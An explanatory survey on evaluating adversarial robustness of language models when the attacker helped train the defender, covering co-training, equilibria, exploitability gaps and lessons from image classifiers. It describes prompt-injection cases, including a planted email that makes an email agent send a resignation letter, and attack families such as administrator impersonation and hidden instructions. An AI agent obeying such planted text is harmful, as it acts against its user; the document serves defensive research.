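# Measuring adversarial robustness when the attacker shaped the defender's training

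## What does it mean for an attacker to shape a defender's training?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model keeps behaving as its developer intends while someone is trying to make it misbehave. Developers improve it largely through *adversarial training*, in which they attack their own model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. Many companies still employ people to write these attacks, a practice known as red teaming, but a large model needs more attacks than people can supply. Developers therefore increasingly use another AI model to write them.

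The practice is only a few years old. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. They suggested training the question-writing model and the chatbot together as a next step. In *MART* (2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues trained both an attacking model and its target over several rounds. The attacking model learned from its own successful attacks, and the target learned from the attacking model's prompts, each paired with one of the target's own answers that had scored as both safe and helpful.

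An automated attacker that generates training attacks is also convenient for measuring robustness, and developers now use the same one for both. OpenAI generated training attacks for its model GPT-5.6 with an attacker called GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has a failure rate of 0.05% on one class of GPT-Red's attacks. That rate could mean that the model learned to resist attacks in general, or that it learned to resist only GPT-Red, in which case a different attacker could still succeed. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and the difference matters to anyone who lets such a model read their mail, because real attackers won't be using GPT-Red. The question is which explanation the evidence supports, and what sort of test could distinguish them.

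### An email agent under attack

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against the company's own browser agent. A user asks the agent, a language model that can read an inbox and send messages, to draft an out-of-office reply. One message in the inbox, sent by a stranger, contains instructions for the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. The agent treats the planted text as a genuine instruction and resigns on the user's behalf, without ever writing the out-of-office reply.

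The agent is the *defender*, the model or system whose resistance is being measured. The *attacker* wrote the message, and can be a person, a program or, as in OpenAI's case, another model. The attack is a *prompt injection*, text that makes a model obey someone without the authority to instruct it. It is *indirect* because the text was in content that the agent read while working. In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to do something its developer forbids.

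He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that jailbreaks and attacks on an email agent call for different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but an email agent that stops working whenever a message looks suspicious also fails to do what its user asked, such as setting up an out-of-office reply. A low attack success rate means little by itself, since an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. *PIPETTE* therefore also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task, with and without an attack.

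The *judge* decides whether an attack worked. In the email case, it can be a short program. For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant, and 839 people took part. An attack counted only if the planted email reached the assistant, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then called its email-sending tool with the right address and text. When the failure is a harmful answer rather than a sent email, the judge is usually a classifier or another language model, and it makes mistakes.

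The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, according to the judge. It depends on the attacker as well as the defender, and on the *attack budget*, which is the attempts, queries or computation that the attacker may use on each case. For example, an attack that works one time in twenty succeeds in about 40% of cases if the attacker has ten independent tries.

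The choice of attacker can greatly change how robust a model appears. Meta SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to withstand prompt injection, and its attack success rate was below 5% on earlier benchmarks, which were built from between 100 and 1,000 template-based attacks. The rate was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks that their contestants had written. The tasks also differed, so the contestants' ingenuity may not account for all of the difference. Still, the earlier benchmarks alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of the model's robustness.

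### The training loop

Adversarial training of an email agent goes roughly like this:

1. The developer holds the defender's weights fixed and runs the attacker on a collection of tasks. Each task pairs something the user wants (a summary of the inbox) with something the attacker wants (a forwarded tax return).
2. The judge scores the results, and the developer keeps the attacks that worked.
3. The developer trains the defender on those attacks. One way is to show it the contaminated inbox and train it to take the action that it would have taken with a clean one. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the defender tries the task many times and earns a reward when it finishes the user's job and ignores the planted one.
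4. The attacker goes to work on the new defender, and the cycle starts again.

Some developers run only one round of attack and training. OpenAI describes a continuing cycle for its browser agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. Its attacker can also test an injection in a simulator and read the defender's full reasoning, which outsiders never see, before finalizing it. This is a fair argument for taking an in-house attacker seriously as a test, because it has information about the defender that a criminal would have to guess.

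Ge and colleagues stopped their loop after four rounds, when only about 10% of the attacking model's new prompts still drew a harmful answer and it was becoming hard to collect enough material for another round. Failures had become rare for that attacker, but a different attacker might still have found many. Ge and colleagues suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, from other methods or from people.

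### The worst case and the measured rate

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim of adversarial training as a formula. They worked on image classifiers, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

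The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ is its correct label. The inner part is the attack, in which the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as those too small for a person to notice. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the attacker chooses the allowed change that makes it as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over pictures drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer part is the training, in which the defender chooses the model's weights $\theta$ to make the average as small as possible.

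The $\max$ makes robustness a worst-case property. If the loss is small even at the maximum, no allowed change will fool the classifier, including changes nobody has thought of. Mądry and colleagues wanted this kind of guarantee rather than a defence against particular known attacks. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so a developer runs an attack algorithm and takes the highest loss it finds. The true maximum is at least that high and may be far higher.

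Language models fit the same scheme with different parts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write it as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\big]$$

where the attacking model $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defending model $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y_D$, and $r$ is the judge's score for the exchange. The signs have swapped because a high score is good for the defender, whereas a high loss was bad. Two difficulties come with the move from pictures to text. The allowed changes to a picture fill a small, well-defined region around it, while an email can contain anything a stranger cares to type. And the judge now sits inside the formula, so even a perfect solution is perfect only by that judge's standard.

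The same reasoning applies to attack success rates. For a defender $D$ and a test attacker $A$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A, D)\;\le\;\max_{A'}\,\mathrm{ASR}(A', D)$$

where the maximum runs over every attacker $A'$ with the same access and budget. The difference between the two sides is the *exploitability gap*. If the test attacker succeeds in 1% of cases and the best possible attacker would succeed in 40%, the gap is 39 percentage points, and the published figure is 1%. Adversarial training pushes down the left-hand side very directly when $A$ is the attacker from training, because that attacker's successes are exactly what the developer trains away. The right-hand side falls only as far as the lesson generalises.

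### Degrees of dependence

The *training attacker* supplies the attacks used in the defender's training, and the *test attacker* produces the published robustness number. A robustness claim is *circular* when it rests on a test attacker that is not independent of the training attacker. Independence comes in degrees, and what a defender can learn from an attacker depends on how the attacker was built.

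The simplest training attacker is a fixed list of known attacks. He et al. name several earlier defences whose developers trained them on templates or hand-designed strings. If the test reuses the list, the defender can pass by recognising the wording. Testing on a different list avoids this, but its attacks are still *static*, meaning that they are written in advance and don't change in response to the defender. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, claims robustness only against static attacks and leaves open how the defence would perform against *adaptive* attacks, which change to suit the defender.

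A frozen attack generator is a language model that writes new attacks while its weights stay fixed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained some defenders against frozen generators for comparison. Memorising strings doesn't help the defender much, because the text keeps changing, but the defender can learn the kinds of attack the generator writes. If most of the attacks pretend to come from an administrator, the defender may learn to distrust supposed administrators and not much else.

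Developers can also train the attacker once, against the original model. In He and colleagues' procedure, the attacker may start as a copy of the defender, and it earns a reward each time an injection works on the original model. The developer then trains the defender on the successful injections. Running the same attacker on the hardened defender shows whether the old vulnerabilities were fixed, but the attacker was never rewarded for finding new ones.

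*Co-training*, or self-play, answers that objection by training attacker and defender together, each rewarded for beating the other. Liu and colleagues have a single model play both sides. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two models and updates them alternately, freezing one while the other learns. Because the attacker keeps learning as the defender improves, it tests the defender harder than an attacker that stopped learning before the hardening began. The defender's training also depends more closely on this attacker than it would on any other kind, since each shapes the other throughout. If the attacker's success rate falls towards zero, the defender may have become hard to attack, or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. The second explanation is plausible because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers tended towards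 *mode collapse*, narrowing to a few techniques that they used repeatedly.

A test attacker can therefore be strong without being independent of the defender's training, as when the two were trained together. It can also be independent but weak, as a list of attacks written by strangers may be. One way to get more of both strength and independence is to use a *fresh attacker*, which somebody trains or designs against the defender after the defender's weights are fixed. *SecOPD* (2026) comes close to this in its tests. It trained a separate attacker for each defence, froze it, and gave it ten attempts at each of 1,024 test cases.

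Even a new attacker may have something in common with the old one or with the defender. It may use the same scenarios, so that a defender trained extensively on email is tested only on more email. It may also share a base model, the general-purpose model that developers start from. In *SecOPD*, the attacker and the defended model both come from the Qwen family, though the attacker is much smaller. It's unclear whether this weakens the test. Perez and colleagues expected a model to be fairly good at finding its own faults, because the problems it has and the problems it can find should overlap. But a blind spot shared by both models would stay hidden.

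Using the same judge for training and testing is harder to justify. Bullwinkel and colleagues had one language model, GPT-4.1, score both sides during training but used other classifiers for the tests. Ge and colleagues used the same reward model, a program that scores answers, to select the training data and to grade the result, though they also asked human raters. On their own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 31.4% before the training to 4.8% after it by the reward model's scores, a drop of 85%. By the raters' judgments, it fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of a little over half. The defender may have learned to produce answers that the reward model scores well, but at least some of the discrepancy probably comes from the way this reward model scores any fairly safe model. It also labelled fewer answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as harmful than the raters did, and neither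 of those models had trained against it.

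## In theory, when does a low failure rate against the training attacker mean real robustness?

A low attack success rate against the training attacker is good evidence of robustness only if the exploitability gap is small. The published rate can't show this by itself, because it is only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

Suppose that three families of attack each succeed 60% of the time against an email agent: messages that impersonate an administrator, instructions hidden in a document's formatting, and instructions split across several emails. The training attacker only ever impersonates administrators, and training cuts its success rate to 2%, which is the figure the developer reports. The best attacker's success rate is still 60%, because hiding instructions in a document works as well as it did before. Training has therefore widened the gap between the reported rate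 and the best attacker's rate from zero to 58 percentage points.

A larger attack budget widens the gap between the two success rates, which become 6% and 94% with three independent tries per case. Testing with a broader attacker helps, but an average across attack families can still mislead. An attacker that picked one of the three families at random would succeed about 41% of the time, 19 points below the best attacker.

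### The argument for co-training

The attacker in this example never changed its approach. In co-training, the attacker earns a reward for any attack that works, so it should switch to hidden instructions once impersonation stops working. If training continues until neither side can do better, the gap should close.

Liu and colleagues proved that, at a *Nash equilibrium*, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In their game, a judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores zero or more. A flat refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful.

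The proof is short:

1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt draws an unsafe reply.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the score down to −1. Since the attacker can't improve on its equilibrium strategy, the equilibrium score must already be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and score zero. It would gain by switching, so the pair wasn't an equilibrium after all.

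This result covers even prompts that the training attacker never sent, because an equilibrium strategy has to do at least as well as every alternative. At an equilibrium, the exploitability gap is zero, so a low failure rate against the training attacker means real robustness. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Where the assumptions fail

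"Every alternative" means every alternative available in the game. If the attacking model can only write administrator impersonations, then a defender that resists those is at equilibrium with it, and the other two families aren't part of the game. Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrites a supplied request into a single prompt, so their game leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) treats red teaming as a game of many turns for this reason.

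An attacker may also fail to find an attack that it is able to write. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in small steps towards whatever has recently worked. If no small variation on impersonation succeeds, and hidden formatting is unlike anything the attacker currently writes, training can get stuck at a local optimum, where no nearby strategy is better. The attacker's success rate then settles at a low value, as it would at a true equilibrium.

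Liu and colleagues' method has a further difficulty: a single model plays both sides. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects the training updates in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. When an attack fails, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update strengthens the attack but also trains the model to correct the weakness that the attack used. Both changes act on the same weights, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that this produces a compromise in which the attacker puts little pressure on the defender.

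They tested this by giving each role its own small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model, then pitting each method's attacker against the other's defender on 100 harmful requests. At 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the shared-weight attackers succeeded 6% of the time, while the attackers with their own weights succeeded 17% and 18% of the time against the shared-weight defenders. During their own training, Liu and colleagues' defenders won nearly every exchange on harmlessness. The prompts and judges differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is what we would expect if the shared-weight attacker had missed some of the defender's weaknesses. A stronger attacker didn't always produce a stronger defender, though. At 14 billion parameters, the shared-weight defender did better on five of the six benchmarks of harmful requests.

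Liu and colleagues' proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose a defender answers a prompt safely nine times in ten, scoring 0.5, and unsafely the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average score is 0.35, which is above zero despite the unsafe replies, and an equilibrium can allow this on prompts the attacker doesn't send. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter condition, a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must do as well as possible on every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. That rules out the unsafe replies, because a refusal would score higher.

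La Malfa and colleagues showed that a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium, if the attacker sends only prompts on which no other reply would score above zero. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by adding harmless requests to the training and penalising the defender for refusing them.

A flawed judge undermines all of these results. Suppose the judge fails to flag harmful answers written in an obscure dialect. The attacker then gets no reward for eliciting them and the defender gets no penalty for giving them, so training has no effect on the problem. If the same judge also scores the test, the published failure rate won't count those answers either.

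Finally, developers have to stop training at some point. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. Even if the attacker's success rate had been low for some time by then, the attacker might still have found a new technique at step 250.

### How the rate can fall without robustness

Mode collapse in the training attacker can make a low failure rate misleading, because a defender that faces only a few techniques may learn to resist only those. *DACE* (2026) calls the result a "shallow equilibrium" that makes the defender look safer than it is.

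The attacker may also stop learning. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts that did well with attempts that did badly, so an attacker whose attempts all fail has nothing to learn from. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the problem with the Elo formula, which chess federations use to rate players. It gives the probability that player $v$ beats player $w$ as

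$$P(v \text{ beats } w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}}$$

where $f$ is a player's rating and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the ratings are far apart, the curve is almost flat, and a small improvement by either player makes almost no difference to the result. A defender that pulls ahead early can therefore leave its attacker with no signal to learn from, and the success rate will stay near zero however many other weaknesses the defender has.

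One check is to freeze the defender and see whether the attacker can still improve. In *CoDeL* (2026), a co-training method for defending agents against indirect prompt injection, the attacker's success rate against a frozen defender rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. This makes it more plausible that the attacker was still searching effectively during co-training, when its success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When the attacks were frozen instead, the rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero. That lower rate is weaker evidence of robustness because the defender only had to learn a fixed set of attacks.

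Cycling is harder to spot because both sides keep learning. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who trains against rock learns to play paper, the next player learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each new player beats the last, but none is better at the game overall. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a *transitive* game, where a single rating for each player predicts who wins, but not in a *cyclic* game, where each player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. They also proved that any symmetric zero-sum game, in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

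The email agent could go through a similar cycle if it forgot old attacks while learning about new ones. With invented numbers, the success rates after each round of training might be:

| The defender has just trained against | Impersonation | Hidden instructions | Split instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Hidden instructions | 40% | 2% | 60% |
| Split instructions | 60% | 40% | 2% |
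| Impersonation again | 2% | 60% | 40% |

A developer who tests each defender with the attack it has just trained against will report a 2% failure rate every time, even though the best attacker succeeds 60% of the time against each defender.

The analogy has limits. An attacker and a defender have different options, so Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them directly. More importantly, no move in rock-paper-scissors beats every other move, but an email agent could in principle resist all three families at once. The cycle in the table comes from forgetting, which a developer may be able to prevent.

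### Training against a population

The simplest remedy is to keep the old attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *fictitious self-play*, in which each new player trains against an even mixture of all previous players. This prevents cycles, but much of the training is against opponents that have become easy to beat. A prioritised version therefore chooses opponents according to how often the player beats them.

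The *double oracle* algorithm chooses the mixture more carefully. Each side starts with a short list of strategies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, then adds to each list the strategy that does best against the other side's equilibrium mixture, called the *best response*. It repeats this until neither side can improve. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper is the equilibrium of the game with rock and paper, and the best response to it is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats that.

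The double oracle algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to list every strategy first, as it did here, and nobody can list every possible email. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to large games with *policy-space response oracles*. The lists contain trained models instead of single moves, and reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response. For a language model, this would mean training each new defender against a weighted mixture of attackers, and each new attacker against a weighted mixture of defenders. The guarantee then depends on how well reinforcement learning finds best responses, and it can miss an attack for the same reasons as in ordinary co-training.

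Lanctot and colleagues also measured how closely players can adapt to the opponents they trained with. They repeated the same training on a laser tag game, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. On one small map, players who had trained together scored 30.4 points between them, while players from separate runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On another map the loss was 72%. Training against mixtures of opponents, with a faster approximation of policy-space response oracles, reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. Two other games showed almost no loss under ordinary training, so the problem depends on the game. A joint score in laser tag is also not the same measure as an attack success rate. Still, changing the seed was enough to make an opponent unfamiliar in laser tag.

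Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three population methods on two games about dividing limited resources, and the final self-play agent did worst. Keeping every agent self-play produced during training narrowed the gap. In one of the games, this collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods, which suggests that saving old attackers is worthwhile even without a sophisticated algorithm. Wallace and colleagues vary the defenders instead, training GPT-Red against a collection of them.

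A population can still have gaps. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is simply better, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that any finite collection of players can mislead in this way. A population can also fill with specialists, each exploiting a weakness that only one opponent has. Training on many attackers from the same family would add little coverage.

### Measuring the gap with a trained attacker

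A developer can estimate the gap by training a fresh attacker against the fixed defender, since finding the best response to an opponent that no longer changes is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) developed this method for board games and poker. The trained attacker is rarely the best possible one, so its winnings are again a lower bound on exploitability, but usually a much tighter one than a match against an existing opponent provides. In games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the paper's neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of it.

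Their poker results show why a strong test opponent isn't enough. They matched a poor player of Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, against a nearly perfect one, which won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy is designed to avoid losing, not to exploit mistakes. Likewise, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. A generally capable attacker may similarly miss a weakness that an attacker trained on this particular defender would find.

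Different attackers also miss different weaknesses. In a larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained opponent with a search that used a hand-designed rule. Against a player who always called, the trained opponent found 69% of the exploitability and the search found 99%. Against a player who acted at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the search found 65%. The highest result from several attackers is therefore a safer estimate than any single attacker's result.

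Even a newly trained attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the defender. Timbers and colleagues' method beat a chess agent trained for 50,000 batches, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. Better opponents existed, since the chess agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The same method did produce an attacker that beat a strong Go agent.

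Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as one who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it succeeds. For an email agent, the equivalent would be reporting the gap at several attack budgets, since a weakness that takes a million queries to find matters less than one that takes ten.

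### How far training generalises

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, built a mathematical model of how far adversarial training generalises, in which an evaluator and a trainer take turns. The evaluator sends a batch of adversarial prompts, and the trainer fine-tunes the defender on those prompts or on variants of them. Prompts are points in a space where similar prompts lie close together. Training on one prompt protects the defender against every prompt within a distance $\varepsilon$, the *generalisation range*. In round $n$, the share of the evaluator's prompts that still succeed is

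$$r_n=\frac{|E_n\setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}$$

where $E_n$ is the new batch, $D_n$ is the training data so far, and $V_\varepsilon(D_n)$ is everything within $\varepsilon$ of that data.

Wang and colleagues worked out the simplest case, where the prompts lie on a circle of circumference 1. In their example, the evaluator has five evenly spaced prompts, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and sends one per round. The trainer can make a variant of a prompt by moving it a third of the way round the circle. A variant of the prompt at 0 lands at 1/3, which is 1/15 away from the evaluator's prompt at 2/5.

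If $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/15, the variants don't protect against any of the evaluator's other prompts, so the trainer has to deal with the prompts one at a time. The evaluator succeeds five times in a row and then runs out of new prompts. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly more than 1/15, each variant can cover another of the evaluator's prompts, and the evaluator succeeds only three times. In general, if the evaluator has $p$ evenly spaced prompts and the trainer moves prompts by $1/q$, the threshold is $\gcd(p,q)/(pq)$, where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

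The failure rate reaches zero both above and below the threshold. Below it, the defender has only memorised five prompts. A sixth from elsewhere on the circle would probably succeed, and an attacker who could keep inventing such prompts would keep succeeding. The rate can also reach zero before the defender is protected against all of the evaluator's prompts. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the trainer can block the evaluator's next prompt after a single round, because the evaluator sends its prompts in a predictable order. Blocking them all may take many more rounds if the trainer can add only one variant per round.

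Wang and colleagues then tested whether real models generalise over a limited range. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 47 jailbreak prompts, and tested them by sampling ten replies to each of 2,999 others. In all three models, the refusal rate depended strongly on how close a test prompt was to the nearest training prompt. The models refused at most one in thirty harmless requests, so they hadn't simply started refusing everything.

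The experiment used small models, a single judge and a very light form of fine-tuning. Training on thousands of varied attacks might well widen the generalisation range. But a training attacker that has collapsed to a few techniques produces many prompts that lie close together, which is where fine-tuning worked best for these three models.

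## What did image classifiers teach about testing a defence with the attack it was trained on?

Researchers first measured this problem in image classifiers. Between 2016 and 2020, they found several that resisted the attack used to train them but failed against a slightly different one.

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. The *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$, limits those changes. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures, so a higher number is better for the defender.

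### One step or many

Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient of the loss. For each colour value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

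$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

One of the networks they attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM finds the best possible attack if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. If the loss curves, the direction that looked best at the original picture may soon be the wrong one. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

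$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker can also start from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result. With 50 steps and 10 starts, PGD needs 500 gradient calculations per picture, while FGSM needs one. Adversarial training repeats the attack throughout training, so developers had a strong reason to prefer FGSM.

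### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by replacing half the pictures in each training batch with attacked versions. When they trained and tested with FGSM at a budget of 8, the classifier labelled 88.7% of the attacked pictures correctly but only 76.6% of the untouched ones, apparently because the attack made the pictures easier to recognise.

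FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the loss. Kurakin and colleagues believe that it therefore alters each picture in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, and that the classifier learned to recognise the alteration. They called this *label leaking*. The effect vanished when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and instead pushes the picture towards the class the classifier rates least likely. Accuracy was then 73.4% on attacked pictures and 77.3% on untouched ones. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the correct label.

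Label leaking isn't always so obvious. Kurakin and colleagues went back to an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leaking prevented.

Even the least-likely-class attack was a misleading test. A classifier trained on it was 74.5% accurate against it at a budget of 8, compared with 27.2% for a classifier with no adversarial training. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attack as ten small steps instead of one large one, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of the classifier without that training.

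### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues still had some reason for optimism, because their many-step attacks rarely worked on any classifier other than the one they were calculated for. An attacker without access to the defender would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the defender seemed to resist.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a classifier trained on a one-step attack was still vulnerable to variations of that attack. The classifier mislabelled 26.6% of pictures under the attack used in its training, not far above its 22.0% error on untouched pictures. When they calculated the same attack on a different, undefended classifier and reused the altered pictures, the error rose to 36.3%. When they attacked the classifier directly but used half the budget for a random move before the gradient step, the error rose to 64.8%.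 This attack still needed only one gradient calculation and stayed within the same budget.

The random move helped because the loss curved sharply close to each original picture, so the gradient there pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack. Tramèr and colleagues explain that training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The classifier can become robust to every small change, or it can distort its own gradient so that the attack no longer finds the harmful changes. The second is an example of *gradient masking*.

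Several measurements support this explanation. The one-step and many-step attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.13 on an ordinary classifier and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average size of the gradient was larger after training, so the gradient hadn't simply faded. Training also made the attack itself weaker against other classifiers. An undefended classifier mislabelled 39.2% of the altered pictures when they were made using an ordinary model and 31.1% when made using the adversarially trained version of that model.

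As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed *ensemble adversarial training*, which takes some of the training attacks from other classifiers whose weights are fixed. The defender can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient. The table gives error rates for three versions of the same classifier. The last column shows the highest error from a range of attacks calculated on classifiers that were not used in training.

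| Training | Untouched pictures | One-step attack on the classifier itself | Worst attack from held-out classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| One-step attacks on itself and three other classifiers | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A developer who chose between the last two classifiers by their error under the one-step attack would have picked the one that resisted outsiders less well. Using two other classifiers instead of three gave almost the same protection, with a worst error of 34.0%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attacks from the defender and that greater variety added little.

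The protection didn't extend to attackers with full access to the classifier. Under many-step attacks, or one-step attacks with a random start, the error was about as high as before. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error from future outside attackers that holds only if those attackers aren't much stronger on average than the ones in training.

A larger classifier trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the other contestants' attacks. The eventual winner, which used a different technique, had the same average but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

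### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM training because it took so little compute. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a budget of 8. A classifier trained on plain FGSM labelled 85.18% of untouched pictures correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 starts. When they started FGSM from a random point during training, accuracy under the same PGD test was 44.01%. Training on seven-step PGD raised this to 50.69% but took more than five times as long.

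A weak training attack can therefore produce real robustness, but small training details can eliminate it. With a random start, accuracy under PGD was 46.06% at a step size of 10 but zero again at 16.

Wong and colleagues found that the failures happened suddenly, and called them *catastrophic overfitting*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such failure in plain FGSM training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen accuracy double just as the classifier lost all its robustness to PGD. Before the collapse, FGSM had been a good test, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

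When the collapse occurred, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the gradient at each picture no longer resembled the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, so a single step became almost useless for finding a harmful change. They reproduced the problem in a network with only four filters (small pattern detectors). One filter had come to amplify noise, and setting it to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

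Wong and colleagues suspected that the training attacks lacked variety, because plain FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full budget and the classifier rarely sees anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the intermediate changes weren't needed. When they restricted PGD to full-budget changes during training, robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. The important difference was that PGD searched in several steps. They argue that random starts help mainly by making the changes smaller on average. When they stopped both kinds of training early, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step and no randomness reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with random starts.

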